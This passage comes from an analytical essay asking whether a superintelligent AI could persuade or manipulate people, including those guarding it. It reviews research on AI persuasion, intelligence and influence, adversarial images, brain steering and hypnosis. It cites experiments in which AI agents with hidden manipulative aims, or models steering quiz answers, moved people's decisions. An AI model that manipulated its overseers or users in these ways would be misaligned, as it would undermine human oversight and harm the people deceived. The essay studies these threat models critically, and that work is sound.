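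Some skeptics have changed their argument in response to such results. Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, concedes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that models have become very good at changing minds in conversation, but he doubts that this ability will easily become influence in the real world.

The average effect can also be small when a few people move very far. If one viewer in 1,000 switched sides completely after seeing an advertisement, the average would move by only 0.1 percentage points. That is too little for Coppock and colleagues to detect, and comparing Democrats with Republicans would not identify these viewers. Romance fraud shows that some people can be moved this far. Every year some people send their savings to a supposed lover they have never met, although most who receive the same first message ignore it.

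Skeptics can reply that fraudsters are better at finding victims than at persuading people. Fraudsters contact huge numbers of people and continue only with the few who answer. This works when anybody's money will do, but not for an AI that has to persuade the particular people guarding it.

### Acting against one's own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI is better compared with electricity or the internet than with a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and experiments could test this.

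The prediction is about actions, so it could hold even if AI were superb at changing opinions. It also compares AI with trained humans, so a chatbot talking someone into something harmful would refute it only if a skilled person would have been less successful at the same task.

In a donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems raised more money than professional fundraisers did. This comes close to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. But many people give to charity without any persuasion and are glad they did, so it is doubtful that these participants acted against their interests.

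Experimenters have also had language models steer people towards wrong answers in a quiz with cash prizes. The participants got fewer answers right and earned less, and the models were more persuasive overall than humans who had been promised bonuses for success. The participants were trying to win money and did not know that the advice they trusted was costing them money.

Whether this counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on what "against their own self-interest" means. If it includes harm that people don't see coming, the quiz is evidence that the prediction is already failing, at least for small sums. If it means that people must know they are harming themselves, the quiz doesn't test the prediction, and a test that did would be hard to run ethically. The first reading matters more for safety, because an employee who gives a password to a convincing impostor does as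 much damage as one who knowingly betrays the company.

### Do the same defences work against a machine?

Mercier's theory describes defences that people developed against other people, such as judging a speaker partly by signals that are hard to fake. A person who can discuss a disease fluently and in detail has probably studied it, so it makes sense to trust them more. But a language model can easily produce equally fluent detail about something false. People also find it hard to work out a machine's aims, which may be those of its maker, of whoever pays for it, or of neither.

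Geoff Tomaino, who teaches marketing at the University of Florida, has studied a defence that seems to weaken when people talk to AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to persuade participants of the opposite view.

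People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but see an AI's opinions as fixed, so they don't think arguing with one is worth the effort. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for their original view, which strengthens it, so they are easier to persuade when they don't argue.

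Tomaino reports further experiments that support this explanation. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a single message they could not answer. He does not give the size of these effects. People may also defend their views on politics or religion more fiercely than their views on exercise.

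Other research on the AI label is mixed. Research described by Stanford (2025) found people more open to opposing political views when the arguments were attributed to AI. In an earlier debate experiment covered by the magazine Reason, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. But they were guessing, and some may have guessed AI because they had lost the argument. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, GPT-4o weakened conspiracy beliefs about as well when it was presented as an "expert" as when participants knew it was an AI. Evidence may have mattered more there than in a chat about exercise.

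People keep some resistance to persuasion when the speaker is a machine. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions resisted change even after repeated exposure to AI-written arguments. Warnings can also increase resistance. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT argued against a misconception each participant held about economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's own party made people push back more and reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, though most of the effect remained.

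## Are more intelligent people better at influencing others?

Bostrom's case for social manipulation as a superpower assumes that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also have far more influence over us. Nobody can test that directly, but psychologists have measured for decades whether intelligent people have more influence than others. If they have much more, a machine of still greater intelligence might have even more influence, but if they have only a little more, intelligence alone will not make an AI irresistible, and proponents need to point to some other advantage.

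Most of the studies compare general cognitive ability, a person's overall level across mental tasks, with success at leading, selling or negotiating. The results are indirect evidence about persuasion, because all three activities involve other tasks as well. A manager also plans work, for example, and a salesperson decides which customers to call.

### Leadership

In 2004 the psychologists Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies pooled 151 samples from earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) note that personality traits correlate about as strongly with effective leadership, from 0.16 to 0.24. The earlier studies looked at one kind of trait at a time, so they could not show whether intelligence and personality contribute separately.

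With a correlation of 0.2, someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence (an IQ of about 130, higher than roughly 98% of people) would be expected to be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average in influence. If influence follows a bell curve, that level is higher than about 66% of people's, and someone with this IQ would be more influential than a randomly chosen person in about 61% of pairings. That advantage would be useful to a company hiring hundreds of managers, but it is small for such exceptional intelligence.

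The size of a 0.4 standard deviation advantage in practice depends on how much persuaders differ, and the human persuaders in the 2026 expert experiments differed little from one another. If the standard deviation among persuaders were one percentage point of opinion change, the very intelligent person's advantage would be 0.4 percentage points.

### Can a leader be too intelligent?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued in 1985 that each extra IQ point should bring a smaller gain in influence, and that the gains should eventually become losses. A single correlation can't show this pattern because it fits the same gain to every extra point. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) sets out Simonton's reasoning and tests it.

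In Simonton's simplest model, people accept a leader who is better than they are at solving problems. On the IQ scale he used, where one standard deviation is 16 points, someone with an IQ of 100 is smarter than 50% of the population, someone with 116 is smarter than 84%, and someone with 132 is smarter than 98%. The first 16 points above average therefore add 34% of the population to the leader's potential followers, and the next 16 add only 14%. Any further increase can add at most the remaining 2% or so.

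His next model adds that followers must understand the leader. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to about 16 points above them, and that leaders do not simplify what they say. The third model also counts potential critics, the people smart enough to challenge the leader. Influence then depends on the share of people who can follow the leader minus the share who are smarter:

| Leader's IQ | People up to 16 points below the leader | People smarter than the leader | Difference |
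|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 119 | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 16% | 3% | 13 |
| 140 | 6% | 1% | 5 |

The difference is largest at an IQ of 119, about 1.2 standard deviations above average. A leader with an IQ of 140 has almost no intellectual rivals, but most of the audience can't follow them. If the group's average IQ is higher, the best IQ for its leader is higher by about the same amount.

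To test this, Antonakis and his co-authors collected ratings of 379 middle managers, most of them at seven multinational companies. The 2,905 raters were mainly subordinates, with some colleagues and bosses. The researchers asked each company's personnel office, not the managers, to supply representative raters. They also gave 171 of the managers a 12-minute intelligence test. The average score corresponded to an IQ of about 111.

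Ratings of good leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The theory had predicted a peak at 124, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The same curve appeared for eight of the ten leadership styles that people associate with effective leaders, and for ratings of how effective and satisfying the managers were.

The decline at the top is less certain than the rise below it. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which would put only about 40 of the 171 managers above 120 and about ten above 130. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which cannot level off, so it would have shown ratings falling even if they had stopped rising at 120 and stayed flat.

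The ratings also measured how leaders came across, which may differ from what they achieved. Antonakis and colleagues warn against concluding that high intelligence doesn't matter for leadership. They cite Simonton's research on American presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance. But the brightest presidents had won by the narrowest margins. Intelligence seems to have helped presidents more with governing than with winning votes, although the research covered only about 40 presidents, none of whom had taken an intelligence test.

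### Selling

Sales figures are a closer measure of persuasion than supervisors' ratings. *A Metaanalytic Review of Predictors of Job-Performance for Salespeople* (Vinchur et al., 1998) found that salespeople's general cognitive ability correlated 0.40 with their supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with their actual sales. A salesperson two standard deviations above average in intelligence would therefore be expected to be rated higher than about 79% of colleagues, but to sell more than about 53% of them.

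One explanation is that supervisors give intelligent employees credit for being impressive. Another is that ratings cover useful work that doesn't show up in sales figures, such as training new colleagues. The meta-analysis counts against a third explanation, that sales depend too much on luck and territory for any trait to predict them well, because a drive to achieve correlated 0.41 with the same kind of sales figures.

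A later Dutch study suggests that intelligence can help or hurt salespeople depending on their social skills. At a company selling print advertising, researchers gave all 171 salespeople a reasoning test and compared the scores with a year of sales, adjusted for each person's target. The correlation was −0.16, so the more intelligent salespeople tended to sell slightly less. Higher intelligence went with higher sales among those who described themselves as good at dealing with people, but with lower sales among the rest. The worst results came from intelligent salespeople who rated their social skills low.

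The researchers found the same combination of effects among 107 salespeople at 31 other firms, in industries such as banking, consulting and pharmaceuticals. This time they used managers' ratings, but told the managers to consult sales data when making them. Intelligence had almost no overall link with these ratings (0.01). That fits the idea that managers otherwise reward intelligence for its own sake, although one modest sample isn't enough to confirm it.

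The researchers suggest that customers who cannot follow a clever salesperson feel embarrassed and stop talking openly about what they need. This resembles Simonton's account of leaders who lose their followers. Both accounts attribute the problem to how intelligent people talk to others, which they could in principle correct.

### Negotiating

Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in the meta-analysis *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, found that all three predicted negotiation results, including how much money negotiators obtained for themselves. The links were stronger in real-life data than in laboratory studies. These findings challenged negotiation researchers' long-held belief that a person's traits hardly affected the outcome. But Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, describes the results as relatively weak compared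 with what intuition suggests, and emphasises that both parties shape every outcome.

Whether intelligence helps in a negotiation depends partly on whether one side can gain only at the other's expense. In a classroom exercise, 184 pairs of management students haggled over the price of an industrial product. The seller could accept anything above $10 a unit and the buyer could pay up to $35, so any gain for one was an equal loss for the other. Scores on the business school admissions test correlated only 0.09 with buyers' gains and 0.02 with sellers' gains. The price a student had hoped for was a far better predictor, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.60, but students reported their hopes after the negotiation, when the result may have affected their memory.

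Intelligence seems more useful in negotiations where both sides can gain. Suppose a new employee cares most about holidays and the employer cares most about the starting date. If each gives way on what matters less to them, both end up better off than if they had met halfway on both. Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, report that four earlier studies found a small positive link between intelligence and a pair's total gain from such deals. Finding such a deal is a kind of problem-solving, and people who are good at it aren't necessarily good at getting the better of someone.

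Schlegel and colleagues ran a job negotiation experiment with 130 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Pairs had 30 minutes to agree on eight points, including salary and holidays, and earned real money based on the terms they reached. Intelligence was unrelated to the results, but the sample was too small to detect weak effects reliably, so a small benefit remains possible.

Laboratory exercises may also leave out the preparation that an intelligent or diligent negotiator would do. *From Preparation to Performance* (2025) describes studies that loosened the usual restrictions on bargaining. Conscientious people planned more and got better results for themselves, a link that the earlier meta-analysis had not found. If much of the advantage comes from preparation, an AI that can do hours of it in a few seconds could benefit more than any human.

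### Emotional intelligence and political skill

Like general cognitive ability, emotional intelligence as psychologists currently measure it is not a source of great influence. Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. *Emotional Intelligence as Evaluative Activity* (2023) reports that people who score well on tests of it tend to have slightly better health and well-being, with correlations of around 0.2 that often fail to replicate. The results for social life are inconsistent and seem to depend mainly on the ability to manage emotions.

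Schlegel and colleagues also tested how well their negotiators could recognise emotions from people's faces, voices and posture in short video clips. Partners found negotiators who were good at this more likeable, and their pairs earned more in total, but the skilled emotion reader's partner was the one who earned more. Skilled emotion readers apparently used their ability to cooperate. An AI with the same skill and a different goal might use it against its partner, but these results don't show how well that would work.

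Political skill is the ability to understand people at work and use that understanding to influence them. In a 2015 meta-analysis, the management researcher Timothy Munyon and colleagues found that political skill predicted job performance even after they accounted for personality and general cognitive ability. But researchers usually measure political skill by asking people how good they are at networking and winning others over. Recent success at work may lead people to rate themselves more highly, which could explain some of the link.

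### Are intelligent people harder to persuade?

Intelligence may also protect the target. The psychologist William McGuire pointed out that to be persuaded, a person has to take in the message and then accept it. Intelligence should help people take in a message but make them less likely to accept it, because they notice more of the argument's faults.

The following numbers are invented to show how the two steps combine:

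| Listener's intelligence | Understands a difficult argument | Accepts it once understood | Persuaded by a difficult argument | Persuaded by a simple slogan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 60% | 18% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% | 20% |

Everyone understands a simple slogan, so only acceptance matters, and the least intelligent listeners are the easiest to persuade. With a difficult argument, people of average intelligence are the easiest to persuade, because they understand more than the least intelligent listeners and object less than the most intelligent.

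Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood reviewed the experiments in 1992 and found that more intelligent people were generally harder to influence. McGuire's model predicts this if most of the messages were easy to follow.

A believer might extend this result to AI, arguing that if people of low intelligence are easier to influence, a superintelligence might easily influence everyone, since everyone would be unintelligent by comparison. But the experiments compared different listeners who received the same messages, and did not vary the gap in intelligence between speaker and listener. A more intelligent speaker does not make the listener worse at noticing faults, so the speaker would have to produce arguments whose faults are harder to notice. The two sides disagree about how much harder to notice those faults can become.

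### From clever people to AI

Studies of this kind can understate the importance of intelligence. Managers have passed selection by schools, job interviews and promotions, so few have low scores, and this narrower range weakens the correlation. Errors in the tests and the ratings weaken it too. In the study by Antonakis and colleagues, test scores varied about 14% less than in the general population, the researchers treated the test as 85% reliable, and the averaged ratings had a reliability of about 60%. In a similar sample, correcting for the narrower range and both kinds of error would raise a correlation of 0.2 to about 0.32. The person with an IQ of 130 would then be ahead of about 74% of people in influence, up from 66%.

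Selection can distort the results in another way. A manager promoted despite an unremarkable test score probably had some other strength, such as charm or persistence. Less intelligent managers will therefore tend to have more of these strengths, which hides part of the benefit of intelligence.

Statistical corrections can also exaggerate correlations. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), in *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?*, describes how Sackett and colleagues re-examined such corrections in 2022. Psychologists had believed for half a century that cognitive ability was the best predictor of job performance. The new analysis suggested that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, may predict it better.

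Another problem with studies of leadership is that a manager's influence comes partly from the job. Employees follow instructions from someone who decides their pay even if they find that person unconvincing. Intelligence could therefore correlate more strongly with leadership than with persuasion. But if intelligence helps people reach powerful positions, comparing managers only with other managers misses that benefit.

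Even after these adjustments, the findings on human intelligence don't show that greater intelligence would make persuasion irresistible. If the correlation is 0.2 and influence keeps rising with IQ in a straight line, a person would need an IQ of about 330 to be expected to have more influence than 999 people out of 1,000. IQ scores rank people against other people, so nobody knows what a score of 330 would mean. There is also no evidence that the line stays straight, and the study of middle managers suggests that it bends downwards well before 330.

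Believers can answer that differences in intelligence among adults are too small to show what a much larger gap would do. Those differences have little effect on how well adults influence each other, yet an adult can easily deceive a four-year-old about where a toy has gone or who brings the presents at Christmas. But the same adult may fail for an hour to talk the child into going to sleep, despite being smarter, more experienced and in charge of the household. A larger gap seems to make it much easier to deceive people about things they cannot check, but may not make it much easier to change what they want.

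An AI would also differ from a very clever person in ways that intelligence tests do not measure. In Simonton's account, leaders lose followers because they speak to everyone in the same way. Antonakis and colleagues explain that leaders who simplify their message risk sounding condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A chatbot that talks to each person privately can adjust its level for each. If everyone can understand the speaker, Simonton's simplest model applies, and influence levels off at high intelligence rather than declining, because everyone already regards the speaker as the better problem-solver.

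Other advantages do not depend on being more intelligent. An AI with an ordinary salesperson's judgement could know every detail of the product, remember everything the customer had said and answer immediately at any hour. Many copies of it could also run at once. A human or an AI that holds 20 conversations a day and persuades 5% of the people it talks to wins over one person a day, but 100,000 copies of the AI would win over 100,000. Unlike studies of human intelligence, experiments that compare larger and smaller language models can help separate the effect of general capability from these advantages.

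## Can a human mind be hacked like a computer?

A listener can judge an argument or a sales pitch and reject it. Some believers in superhuman persuasion expect a superintelligence to bypass that judgement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, quotes the view that an AI that thinks faster and better than people "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

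### What the comparison claims

Many websites ask for a visitor's name and paste the answer into a database command. If the programmers were careless, an attacker can type database code instead of a name, and the website will run the code and perhaps reveal every customer's records. Large programs are so complicated that nearly all respond to some inputs in ways their programmers never intended.

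The brain is also a complicated physical system that responds to inputs. It evolved in a world where nobody could test millions of sights and sounds for odd effects. Believers conclude that some inputs should make a brain do things its owner would never choose. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making* quotes Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, who made the same comparison. Hackers look for weak points in a system, and Wylie thinks a mind's weak points are its cognitive biases, the systematic errors in how people think.

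The comparison makes three claims: that some input can control a person's actions, that someone could find it, and that it could reach the brain through text, sound or images. The first is the easiest to support. When surgeons apply a weak current to the part of the brain that controls movement, a conscious patient's arm may move, and patients have insisted that they did not move it themselves. This requires opening the skull, however. Every action follows from some state of the brain, but there may be no sentence or sound that produces that state.

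Brains have no known equivalent of a database that runs whatever code it receives. Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison, because they too learn from experience instead of following a programmer's instructions.

### Pictures that fool machines and people

Attackers can fool neural networks with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network respond wrongly. With a picture, the attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer, then changes every pixel a little in the direction that favours a wrong answer. The network may then classify a bear as a truck, while people still see a bear.

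In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether subtle image alterations designed to mislead neural networks also affect people. In one experiment, 389 participants compared two nearly identical versions of the same picture. The researchers had altered one version to make neural networks lean towards "cat", for example, and the other towards "truck". They asked participants which version looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed an omelette, and set no time limit.

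The smallest alteration changed each pixel by at most 2 steps on a 256-step brightness scale. At that level, participants made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that was not used to design the pictures made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

Adversarial alterations to images have a real but tiny effect on people, which Veerabadran and colleagues found by asking a question with no right answer. When participants had to say what a picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with alterations eight times as large. The researchers warn that an effect too weak to matter for one person could still be reliable across a population. Alterations can make a picture seem more like a cat, but the researchers do not know whether an alteration could make a politician look more trustworthy. The earlier paper *What do adversarial images tell us about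 human vision?* found that people's agreement with machines about other adversarial images fell to near chance under tighter controls.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects by designing their alterations with networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. The alterations made them misidentify the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

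These alterations were also much larger, at roughly 8% of the full brightness range for a typical pixel. They can give a picture of a dog some features of a cat, so a person who answers "cat" is partly describing what is there. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) raises the same possibility about alterations of at most 8 brightness steps, some of which made both people and a network see a house as a road. Such pictures show that small changes can affect what people see, but making them is closer to skilful retouching than to hacking.

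Recent work also casts doubt on using neural networks as stand-ins for human vision. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that networks remain far easier to fool than human vision after a decade of attempts to fix them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four of the networks most resistant to being fooled on specially made images. People largely agreed with one another about what the images showed, but each network agreed with people mostly at chance level. An attacker who relied on such a network to predict what people would see would often be wrong.

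### Steering activity in the brain

Other researchers have tried to directly steer activity in the language network, a set of brain areas that process speech and writing. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people while they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They used the scans and GPT-2, an early language model, to build a system that predicts how strongly the network will respond to any sentence. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences for those with the strongest and weakest predicted responses, and showed these to three new people.

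Sentences chosen to excite the brain's language network, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will," raised its response by 85.7% compared with ordinary sentences. Sentences chosen to suppress it, such as "We were sitting on the couch," lowered the response by 97.5%. When four other people read the sentences grouped by type, the effects were smaller, with a rise of 12.9% and a fall of 56.6%.

All three claims hold for this one effect: the inputs existed, a computer found them, and plain text delivered them to strangers' brains. But the response depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. The language network probably responded more strongly to odd sentences because they were harder to understand, and nothing suggests that the readers came to believe or want anything new.

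Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) aimed at much smaller targets in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They worked with three macaque monkeys that had electrodes in a visual area of the brain. They recorded each monkey's responses to pictures one day, fitted a model overnight, and showed the monkey altered pictures the next day. One recording site had produced between 54 and 294 electrical spikes a second, depending on the picture. Nearly invisible alterations raised its average to 514, with little effect on the other recorded sites.

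The researchers controlled neurons precisely through the monkeys' eyes, but they needed recordings from inside each monkey's brain. Their model also predicted that no single alteration would work on every picture, so they had to design a new one for each.

*MindPilot* (2026) describes a system that measures brain activity without surgery, through electrodes on the scalp, and uses the signals to adjust images in real time. Ten people each memorised a picture, and the system tried to generate images resembling it. Its estimates of the resemblance correlated with the participants' own ratings. With live feedback, an attacker would not have to predict a brain's responses in advance, but the target would have to be wearing electrodes, which few people do while chatting with an AI.

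Flashing lights can override normal brain activity. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* showed red and blue flashes about 12 times a second and sent nearly 700 people in Japan to hospital, many with seizures. Millions of viewers saw the same flashes, which nobody had tailored to their brains. But a seizure is like a program crashing, not obeying an attacker. It takes a much more specific error to make a program run chosen commands than to crash it.

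### Steering simple choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) came closer to controlling behaviour. They trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played a simple game. They then trained a second network, the adversary, until it could steer the first network's choices, and tested the adversary on 157 new people.

Each person chose between two squares 100 times and won a cent whenever the chosen square held a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares held rewards, to make people prefer one of the squares. It had to put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so neither was better overall, but people chose the adversary's square 70% of the time. The adversary put rewards on that square when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose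 that one.

In another game, participants had to press a key for a common symbol but not for a rare one. By choosing when the rare symbols appeared, an adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. In a third game, participants could entrust money to the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. It repaid generously at first and then kept more once people trusted it, a tactic that human swindlers also use.

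These adversaries worked by controlling rewards and the order of events, not by persuading anyone with words. An AI in a chat window usually lacks that control. In a news release by Australia's science agency, CSIRO (2021), Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering".

A trained adversary may not be necessary. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their hand-designed algorithm, which won an international competition based on almost the same game. It rewarded the target side in a regular pattern, such as every third choice, and interrupted the pattern whenever the player tried the other side. Players chose the target side 69.8% of the time. The two results come from separate experiments, but they give no sign that the trained adversary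 was superhuman at this task.

The competition's organisers, however, report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that mathematical models of learning were the most successful way to design reward schedules fixed in advance.

The hand-designed algorithm shifted choices by 1.16 standard deviations, but effects this large may not occur outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice, such as making one option the default. The average effect was only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes.

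Conversation can also steer decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 233 people in which AI agents with hidden manipulative aims influenced both financial and emotional decisions. But an agent with only a manipulative aim could be as effective as one that also used established psychological strategies. If biases worked like flaws in software, as Wylie suggests, the strategies should have given the second agent a clear advantage.

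### Why a brain is harder to attack than a program

Someone who wants to break into a phone can buy the same model, crash it thousands of times while perfecting the attack, and then use the attack on millions of identical phones. But nobody can buy a copy of a particular person's brain, and a person remembers failed attempts and may become suspicious. Dezfouli and colleagues show that an attack can work less well on a different kind of learner from the one it was practised on. In the game with two squares, their adversary trained on human data got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target square only 55.2% of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm got simulated humans to choose it 58.1% of the time.

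Weak effects are especially hard to find by testing one person. An attacker needs about 4,900 choices to distinguish a 52% preference from guessing with reasonable confidence, and no target would sit through that many tests. A company with millions of users could collect that many choices in minutes, but it would learn what works on average rather than what works on a particular person.

Conversation also carries little information. Someone who types 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, choosing each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, conveys at most about 275,000 bits a day. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, so even at one bit per connection, a full description would take about a million years to type. Brains have much in common, so an attacker would not need a full description, but conversation reveals very little of what makes one brain different from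 another.

Even a very capable attacker is limited by how much information a message can carry. Caplan claims that no sentence could make him kill himself. The failure of every sentence so far does not prove him right, because there are about 10⁴³ possible sequences of ten words. But no computer could test them all, even on a simulated person, so an AI would need a way to narrow the search. A short message can still have a large effect if the listener is ready to act on it, as soldiers are when they receive an agreed code word. But most of the soldiers' instructions come from their training, and an AI talking to a stranger cannot count on similar preparation.

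Behaviour may also be chaotic, like the weather, with tiny differences growing until prediction fails. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in predicting someone's brain activity doubled every second. Measuring the brain a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by only about ten seconds. However, an AI that plans again after every reply would not need a long forecast. People can also be predictable even when their neurons are not. For example, most people look up when someone calls their name.

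Finally, people and societies adapt. After the *Pokémon* episode, Japanese broadcasters adopted limits on flashing images, much as a software company fixes a flaw after an attack. But people have to notice an attack before they can adapt to it, and a shift of two percentage points in their choices is much harder to notice than hundreds of people going to hospital. Adapting afterwards also might not help against an AI that needed to succeed only once.

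### Weaknesses that people share

Believers can reply that an attacker doesn't need a copy of anyone's brain, because brains share many weaknesses. In one illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. It works on most people, even after they measure the lines. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* compares adversarial examples to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways. A slight change to the drawing can determine which face seems to be in front.

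The experiments give this reply some support. The sentences written to excite or quieten the language network worked on people who had contributed no data to the model. The adversary that caused extra errors in the key-pressing game received no information about the person playing. Even an attack on a machine does not need an exact copy of the target, since adversarial examples often fool networks with a different design from the one the attacker used.

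However, these shared weaknesses mostly affect what people perceive or how they make choices they hardly care about. Someone who sees two equal lines as unequal can still measure a plank before cutting it. Important decisions depend more on a person's memories, loyalties and fears, which differ between people, so exploiting a weakness that everybody shares probably gives less control over those decisions.

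### What this means for the levels of persuasion

This evidence gives almost no support for arbitrary control, the highest level on the ladder of persuasive power. The experiments do not rule it out, but none of them used sights, sounds or words to make someone perform a chosen action against their will. The macaque experiments come closest in precision, but they controlled activity in a visual area of the brain, not behaviour.

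The choice games provide a little evidence about the hypnotic level, at which an AI uses means people cannot understand to get them to do things they would never normally do. The players did not know how the algorithms were steering them, but they would have chosen the same square about half the time anyway. Research on hypnosis provides more direct evidence.

The evidence is more relevant to the tailored leader, who influences many people at once, than to an AI trying to persuade a single engineer. Nobody has shown that an alteration can shift real decisions as much as it shifted judgements about cats and trucks. If it could, it would change about 200,000 decisions among 10 million undecided people, but it would raise the chance that one undecided engineer makes the decision the AI wanted only from 50% to 52%.

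## What does hypnosis show about controlling another person?

Hypnosis is the most familiar image of words that bypass a person's will. In films, a hypnotist swings a watch, and the victim obeys orders and remembers nothing afterwards. The Canadian psychologist George Estabrooks, who taught in the United States, believed something like this was possible. In Cosmic Pancakes' *John F Kihlstrom Interview (Part 2)*, the psychologist John Kihlstrom recalls that Estabrooks tried to interest the FBI and the CIA in using hypnosis to train "superspies", and thought Hitler had hypnotized the German people into submission. If Estabrooks had been right, some humans would already have reached the hypnotic level on the ladder of persuasive power, and an AI could learn their methods from books.

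### Measuring suggestibility

A session usually starts with an induction. In most inductions, according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the hypnotist asks the person to relax and concentrate on the hypnotist's words. The hypnotist then makes suggestions, for example that the person's arm is getting lighter and starting to float, and finally brings the person back to normal alertness.

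Hypnosis looks like control by somebody else because people feel that their actions happen by themselves. As Hypnosis and Suggestion's *How is hypnosis measured?* explains, people pass the floating-arm test only if the arm goes up and seems to them to rise by itself. The movement alone isn't enough, since anyone can raise an arm on request.

Suggestibility is how strongly a person responds to suggestions, with or without hypnosis. The classic test is the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, one form of which consists of 12 suggestions. The Harvard scale adapts it for groups, and participants score themselves. *Trance states during a mind–body intervention monitored by BIS* (2026) describes a short version. After a 15-minute induction, participants are told that they cannot move an arm, pull their locked fingers apart, bend a stiff arm, shake their head or open their eyes. People who respond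 to four or five of these suggestions count as highly suggestible.

Schiltenwolf, Schreiter and Lush (2026), in *Norms for a German version of the Phenomenological Control Scale*, used a descendant of the Stanford scale that leaves out every mention of hypnosis. They played recorded suggestions to 299 German speakers, who rated how strongly they had experienced each one. These are some of the results:

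| Suggestion | Average strength (0 to 5) |
|---|---|
| A heavy object is weighing down your outstretched hand | 3.6 |
| A magnetic force is pulling your hands together | 3.1 |
| Your arm is too stiff to bend | 2.9 |
| You have a sweet or sour taste in your mouth | 1.9 |
| There is a mosquito near you | 1.5 |
| You cannot remember anything from this session | 1.2 |
| You will press the space bar six times later and forget that anyone told you to | 0.8 |
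| "Happy Birthday" is playing | 0.6 |
| There are only two balls on the screen (there are three) | 0.3 |

Under hypnotic suggestion, most people could feel the pull of an imaginary magnet, but hardly anyone stopped seeing a ball that was in front of them. The suggestion to do something later without remembering the order, which is the most like hypnosis in films, was among the least effective.

People's overall scores roughly followed a bell curve with an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.7. If the curve were exact, fewer than one person in 1,000 would average 4 or more. Researchers who use hypnosis scales set a much lower threshold for "high". *Hypnosis as a Mechanism of Emotion Regulation and Self-Integration* (2026) reports that, by their standards, about 10–15% of people are highly suggestible, 10–15% have low suggestibility, and the rest are in between.

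Suggestibility is a stable trait. The psychologists Carlo Piccione, Ernest Hilgard and Philip Zimbardo retested 50 people who had taken the Stanford hypnotizability test as students about 25 years earlier. In *On the degree of stability of measured hypnotizability over a 25-year period* (1989), they report that the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.71, and that half of the participants' scores had changed by no more than one point out of 12. An AI that identified a highly suggestible person could expect that person to stay suggestible for decades. How useful this would be depends on what suggestions can make people do.

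### Snakes and acid

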